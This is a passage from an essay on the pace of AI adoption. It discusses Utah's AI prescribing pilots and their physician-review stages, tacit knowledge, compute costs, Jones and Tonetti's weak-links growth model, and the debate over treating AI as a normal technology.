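These are examples of the checking cost in the invented five-task office. That cost can fall as models become more reliable, but in regulated work a firm cannot simply decide to check less.

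### Utah's prescribing pilots

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot is limited to adults without severe acne. The system uses photographs of the face and a questionnaire to choose from a list of approved treatments, which includes only creams and other topical products.

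Physicians check less of the AI's work at each stage. The conditions come from Lund (2026), *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, and the last column shows the resulting number of physician reviews.

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Reviews per 100 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 200 |
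| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 100 |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus any escalation or side effect | 10 or more |

The amount of checking could fall to about a twentieth between the first and third stages, even if the AI stays the same. In the first stage, the system may save physicians no time, since two of them look at every case.

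The company, Nolla Health, can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with at least 95% of the prescriptions, no patient has a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third cannot begin before the end of December. Nolla Health says licensed clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If that figure is correct, the system met the 95% target before the pilot started, and the rules, rather than accuracy, now limit the pace.

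An earlier Utah pilot suggests the minimum times may be optimistic. In it, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs, which should be easier than issuing new ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that after seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians reviewing the AI's decisions. In April the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it was running, called for its immediate suspension.

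The results also show how hard it is to measure the AI's errors. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case and usually disagreed with the first. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it. Doctronic would meet the acne pilot's 95% target only by the second measure.

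Liability is also unsettled. Drug Topics (2026) reports that Doctronic accepts that it and its physicians are liable for problems its AI creates. TechTarget cites Michelle Mello of Stanford, who finds the contract unclear about who is accountable if a patient is harmed. The state's contract with Nolla Health is stricter, since the company promises not to disclaim legal responsibility for harm in its terms of service (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Clear liability makes the tool more expensive to offer, but it may also make patients and pharmacists more willing to use it.

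Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool substantially after everyone has accepted it, without fresh scrutiny. The agreement with Nolla Health guards against this by limiting the company to the services in its approved proposal and requiring all parties to sign any amendment. Nolla Health therefore cannot treat another condition until all parties sign, whereas a software firm can let its staff use a new model for new tasks on the day of its release.

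Changes in law can also speed adoption. Utah had to relax its own rules on who may prescribe before either pilot could begin, and the legislature created the office that negotiates such exceptions only in May 2024. But a state cannot waive federal rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the acne system is a medical device that needed federal review before its launch. If it is, other states that copy Utah's approach could still have to wait for that review.

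### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even where mistakes do little damage, an AI system may lack necessary information about the firm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have never written it down. A clerk may know that one supplier always sends its invoices twice. They expect AI developers to have to learn such things sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm. Privacy rules and firms' reluctance to share data make it harder for developers to apply what they learn at one organisation to another.

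Tacit knowledge is a stronger objection to Korinek's idea than to AI in general. Skilled workers who install a new technology learn a firm's habits by working there. An AI agent could learn some of them by reading old emails and asking staff questions, provided the firm lets it, so tacit knowledge may delay deep use without preventing it. Researchers could test this by comparing how long firms take to reach deep use when agents do the integration and when outside consultants do. If agents remove the delay, firms that use them should reach deep use quickly without spending more on training and advice.

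### Paying for every use

A firm that bought a word processor in the 1990s could use it all day at almost no extra cost. AI is more like electricity, because every use takes computing power that someone has to pay for. People may already have the devices they need, but companies are still building the data centres that run AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that Anthropic alone has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing capacity and will need more.

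The cost of a given task is falling. Rijo, citing Anthropic's filing, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. Whether lower costs deepen use depends on the task. They would change nothing in the invented office, where the obstacles were checking and set-up, but they matter much more for an agent that works for hours on one job.

Customers seem to care more about price than Appel and colleagues found in 2025, at least for the most expensive models. In August 2026, Willison (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools did well. Cheaper models had probably become good enough for many tasks by then, which would favour deeper use. Meanwhile, if both counts use the same definition, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year grew from 6,000, the figure Anthropic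 had reported to investors, to 11,900 in the filing.

### Tasks that hold up the rest

Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that limit output however well everything else goes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of the economy around them. Suppose AI did a set of tasks that now account for a share $s$ of the economy's costs, and did them in unlimited amounts for free. Output would then rise by a factor of

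$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, no substitution is possible. At one or above, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, free and unlimited software, which is about 2% of the American economy, would raise output by less than 1%. Free and unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth.

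These results depend heavily on the assumption that the amount of every other task stays the same, as if the people whose work AI took over did nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment all moved to the remaining tasks and did as well there as the people already doing them, the exponent would become $1/(1-\sigma)$, and the gain from automating cognitive work would be nearly 80%. The actual gain is probably between these two estimates, because an accountant, for example, would need time to retrain as a nurse.

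Weak links limit how much richer automation makes people, which is a separate question from how much work it takes over. They can also distort measures of depth. Suppose a consultant spends 30 hours a week on analysis and 10 hours meeting clients. AI takes over all the analysis, and she uses the freed time to see four times as many clients. A survey of how many hours she spends using AI might record none, although AI now does three quarters of the work behind each project. The share of hours people spend using AI could therefore fall as automation deepens.

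In the past, the large gains came from automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth of the following seven decades. With the lowest value of $\sigma$ they tried, the loss was still 57%. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify the automated tasks, a step they describe as heroic, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

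Critics mainly dispute how long the weak links will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but forecasts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation earlier than he does. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also argues that economists and AI researchers disagree mostly about bottlenecks.

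AI research offers early evidence on whether AI can overcome a weak link. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. The Next Web describes an Anthropic experiment on that kind of decision, which compared Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is quick progress on a task many people would have considered a lasting weak link, but the evidence comes from only one company and one kind of research.

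### The argument over "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor combine most of these delays into one argument. They call AI a normal technology, a category that includes technologies as important as electricity, and divide its progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider growth in use, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. In Utah, the language model is the invention, the acne app is the innovation, and the three stages of physician review are part of diffusion.

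"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that diffusion will take decades. Its strongest argument is that this pace does not depend on how fast AI methods improve, because firms, courts and regulators would keep moving at their usual speed even after a sudden leap in capability. That argument has held up well against the rapid progress since the essay was published, but its description of software has not. The essay said that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, and cited the million or so lines of code behind a social media feed as evidence that people would still have to build products by hand. Coding agents can now write much of that code.

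Narayanan has since divided the last stage, diffusion, into early adoption and adaptation, in slides from a later talk, *AI as Normal Technology*. With AI coding tools, early adoption is people making simple apps for themselves, while adaptation would be everyone tailoring software to their own needs. This split is close to the one between breadth and depth. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, also stresses that a technology's social effects are hard to predict from its capabilities alone. For example, AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many had expected did not materialise.

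The critics' best reply is that innovation and diffusion also consist of tasks, such as building the product, connecting it to the firm's records, writing the training material and drafting the application to the regulator. If AI can do these tasks, faster invention also speeds up the later stages, and the stages are no longer independent. Software supports the critics on building products, but it is weaker evidence about diffusion, because Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to let Claude write its code.

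Some critics also think the name "AI as Normal Technology" is wrong. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI advisers. If people sign off on decisions that AI has in effect made, counting who formally decides would show little automation even though AI does much of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that when a person must approve every AI decision, the approval tends to become a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins.

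Narayanan and Kapoor also offer predictions for testing their view, such as that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events. These test capability, so they would not show how fast AI spreads. A more useful test would be to pick a kind of work outside software, such as bookkeeping, establish when agents could first do it reliably, and measure how long ordinary firms then took to hand most of it over. If that took only two or three years, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up the claim that diffusion takes decades. If use per worker outside software is still close to today's level in 2029, even though agents can do days of work alone, the critics should conclude that AI does not speed up its own adoption very much.

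In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that forecasters should revise the assumptions behind slower scenarios if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's estimate of 26% for August is about half that threshold, although "leading" work under supervision may not be the same as automating it.

### What is the ceiling if AI can do nearly everything?

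Use of earlier technologies levelled off because there was only so much for them to do. A household, for example, needs only one electric iron. A technology that could do nearly every task would have no such limit, and no earlier case shows how its adoption would proceed.

Many experts still expect a long gap between ability and use. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but did not expect them to take over all human labour until 2116. This 69-year gap is longer than electric motors took to get from their first factory to 80% of factory power capacity. The answers are sensitive to wording and predate the AI agents of the past two years, so the specific years are probably outdated. The gap is harder to dismiss because it implies that respondents did not think capability alone would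 determine how much work AI does.

Jones and Tonetti consider three possible ceilings on automation. In the first, people always keep a small share of tasks, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. In the second, machines take over every task by some date, and growth explodes. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If automation continues at its historical pace, the three paths look the same in the model for the next 75 years, so forecasters could not tell them apart, just as they cannot tell a 60% ceiling from a 100% ceiling in a few years of survey data. If machines improve across the whole economy as fast as they have in the computer industry, the paths separate before 2060.

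Scarce computing power could keep people at work even if AI were better at every task. Suppose an hour of AI time produces \$500 of programming or \$50 of filing, and an hour of a person's time produces \$100 of programming or \$40 of filing. A firm with one hour of each gets \$540 if the AI does the programming and the person does the filing, but only \$150 if they swap. The firm therefore does better by leaving the filing to the person and using its limited AI time for programming. The limit on AI adoption would then rise as new data centres added computing power.

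Other limits would come from what people want. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sports among the tasks that people will probably still do for decades. A capable enough robot could do the wiring, and most homeowners would be happy to let it. But few fans would pay to watch robots play instead of people, however well the robots played. Laws that reserve a decision for a doctor or a judge would also limit adoption because of what people want, and voters can tighten or loosen them.

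The list of tasks also changes as automation spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a task becomes cheap once machines do it, and people move to work that machines do not yet do, much of which may be specifying and supervising what AI does. Jones and Tonetti's figures show how far this shift can go. On their fixed list of tasks that people have always done in some form, such as tilling soil, machines did 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet labour's share of American business income fell only from 65% to 58%.

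The ceiling on AI adoption depends on which list of tasks a forecaster uses. Suppose that by 2050 AI does all the work of 2026, and people fill their time with new tasks that make up a third of all work. AI adoption would then be 100% measured against the tasks of 2026, but 67% measured against the tasks of 2050. The second figure could stay near that level for decades while AI kept taking over new tasks.
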